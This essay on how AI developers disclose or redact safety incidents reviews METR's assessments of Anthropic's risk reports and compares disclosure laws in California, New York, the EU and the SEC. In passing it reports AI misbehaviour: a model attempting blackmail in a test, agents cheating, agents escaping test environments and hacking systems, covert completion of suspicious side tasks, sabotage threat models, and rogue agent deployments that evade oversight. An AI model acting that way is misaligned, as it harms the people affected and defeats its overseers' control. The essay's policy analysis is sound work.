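Anthropic and Google have mostly reported misalignment as OpenAI used to, in research papers and in documents that accompany new models. Anthropic also redacts some incidents from its risk reports. In 2025, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test. Google DeepMind's researchers built a group of agents to solve mathematics problems, and the agents began to cheat, as Clark described. Both companies deserve credit for publishing these embarrassing results. But a report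 that accompanies a new model comes out when the company is ready to sell the model, which may be months after the incident. A model that never goes on sale may get no such report, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only.

OpenAI's research lead Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Developers can also easily abandon a voluntary process. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that US transparency laws wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident.

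### Would developers stop looking?

A duty to publish problems could discourage developers from looking for them. OpenAI learned much of what it knows about its agents by having other AI systems read the agents' written reasoning, and a company that did less of this would have fewer problems to disclose. Disclosure can also lead to legal costs. By early September, 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A nonprofit later sued over the attack. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer that it not look for more incidents.

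American aviation officials faced the same problem after the TWA crash, because pilots wouldn't report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's analysts read the reports, warn the authorities about urgent hazards and remove identifying details. They then publish many of the reports in a database and the main lessons in a monthly bulletin. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

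The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that people will report embarrassing mistakes if they feel safe doing so. It also suggests that a large volume of reports is manageable if someone has the job of sorting them. It is much harder to say how many lives the system has saved, because aircraft and their warning equipment improved over the same decades that flying became far safer. NASA itself cautions that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

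AI developers could copy the protection for individuals fairly easily. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) already forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith and lets them do so anonymously. But the policy doesn't protect the company from regulators, and the company decides whether to look for problems. A regulator could offer developers something like the FAA's waiver, with lower penalties for those that report quickly and fully. As in aviation, the waiver shouldn't cover serious harm or deliberate lawbreaking.

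The anonymity in aviation's reporting system would be harder to copy. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train frontier models, so readers could often guess which company a report was about. One purpose of disclosure is also to let the public know which developer's agents keep escaping, and removing the name would prevent that. Aviation's system is good evidence for publishing lessons and protecting the people who report incidents, but not for hiding which company was responsible.

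A developer that stops looking for incidents also risks having outsiders find them. Within days of the wiki report, independent researchers had found a dozen more affected websites, according to Fortune, and volunteers were still finding new ones when Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could do this only because the agents had written on public sites that kept a record of each edit. Volunteers can't find an incident that never leaves a developer's own computers, such as the message board that one of OpenAI's teams saw in May.

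## When developers black out parts of safety reports, what are they protecting?

Developers seem to black out parts of their safety reports mostly to protect technical know-how, but some of what they hide also bears on how dangerous their models are. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which has repeatedly shown METR, a nonprofit evaluator, the full text of its reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In October 2025, METR found Anthropic's cuts small and reasonable. In autumn 2026, it reported that some material missing from the latest public report made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, and its research look faster, than the public version did.

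A redaction can hide how fast a risk is growing even if nobody at the company wants to avoid embarrassment. The details that show this growth are often the same ones that would help a rival catch up.

### Four criteria for a redaction

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report was about sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a hidden flaw in code or skew safety research. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

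Anthropic said it cut passages from the public version if it expected them to directly increase the risk of misuse, or if they were commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". To cut a passage for the second reason, Anthropic must believe both that it would interest a rival and that the public would gain too little from reading it. Anthropic's technical employees, METR and an internal team that reviewed the report could read the uncut text.

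Anthropic asked METR to judge the cuts by four criteria, which appear in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025):

- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic cut, and how much of it.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
- Balance: whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
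- Materiality: whether any cut mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The cuts covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut in place, so readers could be fairly sure that Anthropic had not quietly changed other passages. METR agreed that the missing text fell under Anthropic's two grounds, and thought that publishing it would in each case have had a "marginal or negative" effect on transparency or safety.

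The only material cuts concerned how much the models had improved. If Opus 4 was only modestly stronger than Claude Sonnet 3.7, experience with the earlier model was a good guide to the new one. Anthropic had estimated the growth in effective compute, which is the computation a developer would need to reach a given performance with fixed algorithms. It also had details on how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize this evidence. In the final version, Anthropic said it had shared the estimate and some of the details with METR, but it didn't publish them.

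METR considered these cuts appropriate even though they were material. That seems reasonable, because a rival could probably have used the estimate to work out how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving. METR also told readers that the hidden evidence had helped persuade it that Anthropic's conclusion held for Opus 4.1 too.

If the estimate had shown an enormous jump, it would have been at least as useful to a rival, so Anthropic's commercial reason for hiding it would have been just as good. But the public would have had a much stronger reason to want it.

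Taken literally, the materiality criterion covers only cuts that bear on a point where METR disagrees with Anthropic. METR sensibly applied it more widely, since the two cuts it judged material removed support for claims it accepted. Outsiders have at least as much reason to care about hidden evidence when METR agrees with Anthropic, because weak evidence would undermine that agreement.

### The Opus 4.6 report

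Anthropic made five cuts in its sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and explained each in a footnote. It labeled four of them "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety reasons". In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same four criteria and broadly accepted the labels, with two reservations.

METR would have labeled the fifth cut "public safety and operational security reasons". A reader who sees only "public safety" will imagine a danger to the public, but operational security means protecting the company's own work and defenses. The two can overlap, since a thief who gets past those defenses might steal a dangerous model.

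METR also noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. "Commercially sensitive" is a broader label than "intellectual property", which suggests something a rival could use. It could describe anything that might cost the company money, including bad news. METR gave no sign that this passage was bad news, and thought that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But a reader of the footnote could not have discovered that the label "intellectual property" was inexact.

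According to METR, Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside to itself. A developer following the seven steps set out earlier would have had to publish that information, because the fifth step is to cut as little as possible.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private and left some of the answers out of the report. METR did not review whether those omissions were appropriate. At least two of the answers changed its opinion of something Anthropic had published:

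- Anthropic argued publicly that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. After learning privately how the scale and training had changed, and running some very uncertain tests of its own, METR decided that Opus 4.5's behavior couldn't provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6.
- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report.

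So the private evidence made one public claim less reassuring and another less alarming. METR could explain both effects without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. Readers could not have spotted either problem from redactions in the public report, because Anthropic had left the information out instead of blacking it out.

METR's review of another Anthropic report, on the risk that models would automate research and development, shows how much an omission can matter. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific cuts in that report, but METR wrote that it "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". It did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the non-public evidence.

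METR said that, based only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A report can therefore pass a review of its redactions and still give outsiders too little evidence to check its conclusion.

### The redaction summary statement

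In May 2026, METR published a report on AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR examined whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

The companies had given METR a good deal of confidential information, and each could decide what METR published about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a "redaction summary statement". METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

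This resembles an accountant's opinion on a company's books. Readers don't see the receipts, but they learn whether someone who did see them thinks the published figures are misleading. METR uses the accountants' word "qualified" for a statement with exceptions. The statement also covers everything METR saw, including any evidence that a company would never have put in its own report.

METR acknowledged the statement's limits. It flagged a redaction only if it judged the hidden information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgment subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but METR did not qualify the statement because of them. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

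A company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether any did. If the company with the worst evidence had left, METR could still have truthfully published the same statement about the others.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That is fair, provided METR would also leave out an equally weak flattering claim. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies should disclose.

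### Evidence that pointed the other way

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered several kinds of catastrophic risk, and METR reviewed two parts of it. For both reviews, METR read an internal version that contained more than the public one.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the first part on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

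A person who read only the public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a description of how a monitor failed could help someone evade it. But that would not justify withholding the fact that the examples made the monitoring look weaker. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and Jurkovic and colleagues said it redacted nothing. If Anthropic was content for METR to publish the conclusion in October, it is hard to see what damage Anthropic would have done by publishing it in August.

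Anthropic doesn't seem to have removed everything embarrassing from the report. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses one case where unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, and another where Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior. A company that mainly wanted to look good would probably have cut those cases too.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the second part, on automated research. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

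*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

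The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But it left out the uncertainty, so readers got a firmer answer than Anthropic had reached internally. When a developer blacks out a number, readers can at least see that something is missing. Publishing only the reassuring part of an estimate is closer to the half-truths that securities law forbids.

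It is also hard to argue that the missing half was dangerous or valuable to competitors. It described no training method, and Anthropic had already announced that AI was making its research significantly faster. A rival would have learned only that the speedup might be slightly more than twofold instead of slightly less.

### When most of the evidence is secret

The same day, METR published a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and other matters. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

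METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

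Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that publishing such commercially sensitive details might help competitors speed up, which mixes a commercial reason with a safety reason.

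The evidence that remains public is quite weak. In its main analysis, METR used an index that combines scores from many tests and found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR's overall judgment also rested on evidence that readers can't see, as did part of its guess that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR called that guess substantially uncertain.

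Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That may be right, but METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know that the hidden evidence mattered to METR's conclusions, but not how strongly each piece supported them.

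The kinds of information Anthropic withheld had changed little. In 2025 it had also cut details of its internal research and of how much its models had improved, and METR thought the public lost little. A year later, the main question was how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, so similar details had become some of the most important evidence of risk. A label such as "commercially sensitive" could be as accurate in the second year as in the first and still cover far more of what the public needed to know.

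### METR's criteria and the classification test

METR weighs a company's interests against the public's, whereas the test for AI developers set out earlier combines the harm test with the purpose ban. The two approaches would agree about most redactions, but not about these:

| Information about risk | METR's criteria | Test for developers |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless detail that would cost the company something to publish and tell the public little | The company may cut it | The company must publish it |
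| A detail of training that rivals could use and the public badly needs | The public's need could outweigh the company's interest | The company may cut it, but must publish what the model did and how serious it was |
| A detail that rivals could use, but that the company would have published if it had been good news | METR doesn't ask about motive, so the cut could pass | The cut breaks the purpose ban, and someone with no stake in the embarrassment must reassess the harm |
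| Evidence that the company never put in its report | METR has mostly not judged whether to include it | The test applies as it would to a marked cut |

METR's approach is better for the first kind of information. Risk reports are long, and arguing over each harmless detail that nobody outside the company needs would achieve little.

The test is stricter than METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report about what counts as harm. METR asked whether disclosure would "impose costs on Anthropic", and a company could count lost sales or a lawsuit as costs. METR qualified this by referring to Anthropic's "legitimate interests", but didn't say whether those include avoiding bad publicity. The purpose ban plainly rules that out as a reason for withholding information.

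The hardest case is a redaction that protects real know-how but also hides evidence that the risk is higher than the public thinks. Suppose a developer's records show that a new training method has removed the main obstacle to automating its research. The developer would have hidden the method even if it had no bearing on risk, so hiding it doesn't break the purpose ban. A rival could use the method, so hiding it also passes the harm test. If these were the only requirements, the developer could let everyone keep believing that the obstacle remained.

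METR's criteria do better here, at least in principle, because the public's interest grows with the danger and could eventually outweigh the company's. But a reviewer balancing the two might let the company hide everything connected with a method if the reviewer thinks it is worth billions to the company, or that disclosing it would dangerously speed up rivals.

To deal with this case, the test needs its limit on competitive secrecy, which lets a developer hide how it trained a model but not what the model did. The developer would therefore have to publish that its models could now do work that had previously held up automation. In the case of METR's study, the limit would let Anthropic withhold its algorithms and detailed measurements, but would probably require a rough account of which bottlenecks remained and how long Anthropic expected them to last.

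Anthropic might reply that even a rough account would help rivals decide what to work on. If a developer announces that a particular obstacle has disappeared, its competitors will spend more on removing the same obstacle. This objection is strongest for a list of specific technical problems, and much weaker for a statement that fewer problems remain than an outsider would guess.

METR's question about materiality would be a useful addition to the test. Officials who classify a document don't have to ask whether the public will draw the wrong conclusion from what is left. But a developer that publishes a safety report is making an argument, so a developer that removes a premise should have to say whether the conclusion still follows from the rest.

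### What readers could learn without the secrets

Marking each cut is the easiest remedy, and Anthropic does this fairly well. A mark shows where something is missing and discourages a company from silently rewriting the text around it, but it may show little else. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists one entry only as "[Appendix redacted]", so the public can't see even its subject. The next appendix, on protecting model weights, starts on the same page, which might suggest that the missing one is also about security.

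A reason for a redaction helps only if it is specific. From "intellectual property protection", a reader can learn which kind of interest is at stake, but not who could use the passage or for what. Anthropic's explanation for cutting most of METR's key evidence was also very broad, covering intermediate measures, bottlenecks and forecasts. A rival could probably do more with a measurement of how well a training method works than with a forecast of next year's test scores, so each deserved its own reason. METR found some of the cuts hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide, so a specific reason won't always be possible.

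A summary can preserve much of the value of a redacted passage, but only if it says what the evidence showed. When METR asked for a summary in 2025, Anthropic told readers that an estimate of effective compute existed and that METR had seen it. Anthropic could also have given a broad range or, if the estimate showed this, said that the increase was too small to make the older models a poor guide. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave this kind of summary in a rescaled chart. Summaries can also be wrong, as the miscounted survey answer showed, so someone should compare them with the full text.

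The most useful remedy for a material redaction is for someone who has read everything to say whether the hidden evidence makes the risk look higher or lower than the public evidence does, or about the same, and how confident they are. Jurkovic and colleagues did this when they reported that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. Their statement took only a sentence, and a rival could have learned hardly anything from it.

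The redaction summary statement tells readers only whether METR's conclusions depend on hidden information. A useful statement would describe the kind of evidence as well as its direction, so that readers who disagree with METR's reasoning could judge how much the evidence should matter to them. Suppose a critic thinks METR gives too much weight to test scores. The critic should discount the hidden evidence if it consists mostly of other test scores, but may have to reconsider if it consists of direct measurements of how quickly research projects finish.

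Some hidden evidence doesn't clearly make a risk look higher or lower. If three careful readers would interpret a hidden chart in three ways, an honest description would call it ambiguous, and the public would learn little from that. Even evidence that clearly makes a risk look "higher" might raise it slightly or double it, so the reader of the full text should at least say whether the difference could change the report's conclusion.

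The public also has to trust whoever reads the full text. Bot Mutiny notes that one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict then reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. A reviewer who depends on that access may report honestly what the evidence shows but still hesitate to object that too much of it is secret.

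An outside reader also can't report on evidence that the company doesn't supply. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could compare it with the public version but not with everything else the company knew. During the later study of AI research, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion by then, so it had no finding for Anthropic to redact.

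In August, Anthropic looked for such omissions by giving its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asking it whether the draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and opened by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's work. The conflict is serious because Mythos 5 was one of the models whose risk the report assessed, and a misaligned model would have a reason to approve a reassuring draft. But the model could search records that METR's reviewers had not seen, and a person could check any relevant incident it found missing from the draft without having to trust the model.

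## What do current disclosure laws let developers withhold?

Current disclosure laws let AI developers keep most incidents from the public, and none of the main American or European rules prohibits companies from withholding information to avoid embarrassment. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to justify any redactions. But developers have to report only the most serious incidents, and only to a government office that keeps the reports confidential. A US securities rule on cyber incidents most closely resembles the classification test, although it is not specific to AI.

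California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows it closely. The EU's AI Act sets general duties, which a voluntary code of practice spells out. The securities rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

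| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code | US: securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, but the code is voluntary | Yes |
| What must a company disclose? | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical safety incidents | The same | Serious incidents and, under the code, safety frameworks and model reports | Cyber incidents that are material to investors |
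| To whom? | The public, except that incident reports go to a state office | The same | Authorities, with summaries for the public in some cases | The public |
| How fast must it disclose incidents? | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours after it has reason to believe one occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | "Without undue delay"; the code's deadlines include 5 and 15 days | Four business days after it judges the incident material |
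| On what grounds may it withhold information? | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Technical details that would hamper its response; delay needs the Attorney General's approval |
| Does any clause bar withholding to avoid embarrassment? | No | No | No | No, but harm to reputation can make an incident material |

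### California

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Because the threshold measures computation and not ability, a very capable model could fall below it if its developer trained it efficiently. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require them to.

Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

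A developer may cut a passage from these documents if doing so is "necessary to protect" one of the interests in the table or to comply with another law. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the developer must describe the kind of information it cut and justify the cut, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. It must also keep the full text for five years.

The word "necessary" in SB 53 rules out some of the cuts that a purpose ban would. If a developer cuts an embarrassing sentence that no rival or attacker could use, the cut protects nothing on the list, so it breaks the law whatever the motive. But SB 53 lets a developer cut a real trade secret that it would have published had the news been good, which a purpose ban would forbid.

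Because the law asks only for summaries of risk assessments, a developer can also leave a finding out of the summary. This is easier than redacting it, because the developer doesn't have to mark or justify the omission. The main protection against this is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

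Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these reports from California's public records law, whether or not publishing them would cause harm. It also exempts the summaries that large developers must send the office, usually every three months, on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. From January 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, containing only anonymized and aggregated information.

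Few incidents will reach the office anyway, because a "critical safety incident" must be one of these:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

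SB 53 would not require a report if a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face killed and injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. To be reportable, it would have to fit the law's last category of incident, which is the only one that covers near misses.

### New York

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to match California's law more closely. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The rewritten law's wording on redactions is almost the same as California's, and it also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services.

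The biggest difference between the New York and California laws is what starts the reporting deadline. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. A developer in New York therefore can't withhold a report because its investigation is unfinished.

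The amendments also weakened the rules on unredacted safety plans. The original act required a large developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety plan for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes. State officials could ask to see that copy. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to keep the copy for five years and gives officials no express right to see it. The attorney general could presumably still demand it in a lawsuit.

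However, the new office can write further rules, including requirements to report or publish information after a critical safety incident, so New York could make some incidents public without passing another law.

The act provides that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property. This clause affects only which risks are big enough to be catastrophic, not what a developer may redact, so it isn't a partial ban on redacting information to protect a company's image.

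### The European Union

The EU requires more disclosure to officials than California does, but may give the public less. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose failure or misuse could do harm on a very large scale. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The authorities must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information.

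The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only developers of these models. According to The Next Web, its reporting deadlines include five days after a developer learns of a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days after it learns of serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A developer would probably have to report the theft of a model's weights under the code even if nobody got hurt. Developers don't have to sign the code, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that signing gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance some other way.

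Signatories also write frameworks and model reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they publish high-level summaries when this is needed to reduce risks, and some models are exempt because they count as "similarly safe or safer". Published summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information, which could include more than trade secrets. The Code reverses the classification rule's presumption, because a signatory may keep a report private unless publishing a summary would help reduce risks.

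It is less clear how the EU rules apply to models during training or testing, when the best-known incidents of 2026 happened. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the code's duties on incidents cover a model's whole lifecycle, including before release. But The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such testing.

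The European Commission may soon have to take a position. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

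### No general federal duty

No federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models if it hasn't yet done concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). But all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers about the safety of their products.

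In mid-September 2026, Congress was considering a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a requirement that companies take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence of their precautions. The reporting bill would do more to fill the gap in current disclosure laws, because it would cover behavior that hadn't hurt anyone.

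A federal law could also weaken what the states require. The Next Web reported in October that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress would override some state laws, though Anthropic called the wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it. The Trump administration has also pushed for a single federal law instead of state laws, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

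### The securities rule on cyber incidents

Since 2023, a company that files reports with the SEC has had to tell the public about any cyber incident it judges material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company has four business days from that judgment to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. It can withhold technical details that would hamper its response, such as an exact weakness in its systems.

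The company can delay any longer only if the Attorney General finds that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Department of Justice (2023) guidelines apply this test to the danger of the announcement rather than the danger of the incident. The Department adds that announcements are dangerous less often than incidents are, and that a company can usually describe an incident in general terms without creating such a risk. Delay might be justified if an attack used a software flaw that nobody can yet fix and announcing it would lead to more attacks.

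The Attorney General can let a company delay announcing a cyberattack by up to 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances a further 60 for national security only. After that, the SEC would have to grant an exemption. The delay can apply to just part of the announcement, so a company might have to say when an attack happened but not how. Asking for a delay doesn't pause the four-day deadline, as Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023) points out, so a company can't gain time with a weak request.

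This rule is very close to the classification test. It makes publication the default, allows delay only if disclosure would cause a specific harm, and sets an end date for every delay. It is stricter in one respect, because a company has to convince the Attorney General, while agencies usually decide for themselves what to classify.

Some companies asked to judge for themselves whether the consequences of disclosing an attack justified a delay, and others asked to wait until they had contained it. The SEC (2023) refused, mainly because the rule doesn't require the kind of detail an attacker could exploit. The SEC admitted that an announcement might still tip off an attacker, but decided that investors' need for timely information justified this risk.

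The SEC's cyber incident rule does not ban withholding information for improper purposes, but it partly makes up for this by what it counts as material. The SEC lists reputational harm and possible lawsuits or investigations among the effects that can make an incident material. So the fear of lawsuits, which led the Atomic Energy Commission to hide its human experiments, gives a listed company a reason to disclose a cyber incident.

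### What materiality leaves out

Materiality measures importance to investors, so danger to everyone else counts only if it is likely to harm the company. A leak that would ruin a small firm may be trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars, even if the leaked file is equally dangerous. The disclosure deadline also runs from when the company itself judges the leak material, although it may not delay that judgment unreasonably.

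The incident must also be an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardizes computer systems or the information on them, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*. An AI agent that breaks into its developer's own servers might qualify, but a model that learns to hide its mistakes during training probably wouldn't, even if that behavior is worrying.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose extending the approach to material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures, major outages, and errors that a company must correct for many customers. This would fix the narrow definition, but most near misses would still be immaterial, and privately held developers would have no duty to report.

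Some evidence suggests that investors currently learn little about AI incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

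Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3 percent, appeared in the filings as specific events. For another three, the filings mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For 278, the researchers found only general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and 84 of these warnings matched both. They found nothing relevant for the remaining 22. To check their search, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures.

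Money and legal trouble seem to explain most of the exceptions. Zillow reported losing about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. The researchers found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often, but with only seven cases they would probably have missed even a threefold difference.

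These figures don't show that companies broke the law or hid anything. Every incident in the database was already public, and some companies may have discussed incidents in press releases or on their websites, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not search. They also did not judge whether any incident was material, and they rated 215 of the 307 as limited in severity.

The study also leaves out the incidents that matter most here. It excludes 243 that involved private companies, and it can't include failures that never became public. It is good evidence that securities filings can't replace a public record of AI incidents, but it can't show how many embarrassing incidents developers withhold.

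### Could trade secrets swallow the duty?

Julius Hattingh, a doctoral student at Yale Law School, argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that trade secret exceptions could defeat the purpose of AI transparency laws. The article appeared two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53 and discussed bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. All four would have let a developer redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, even if the published safety plan no longer made sense.

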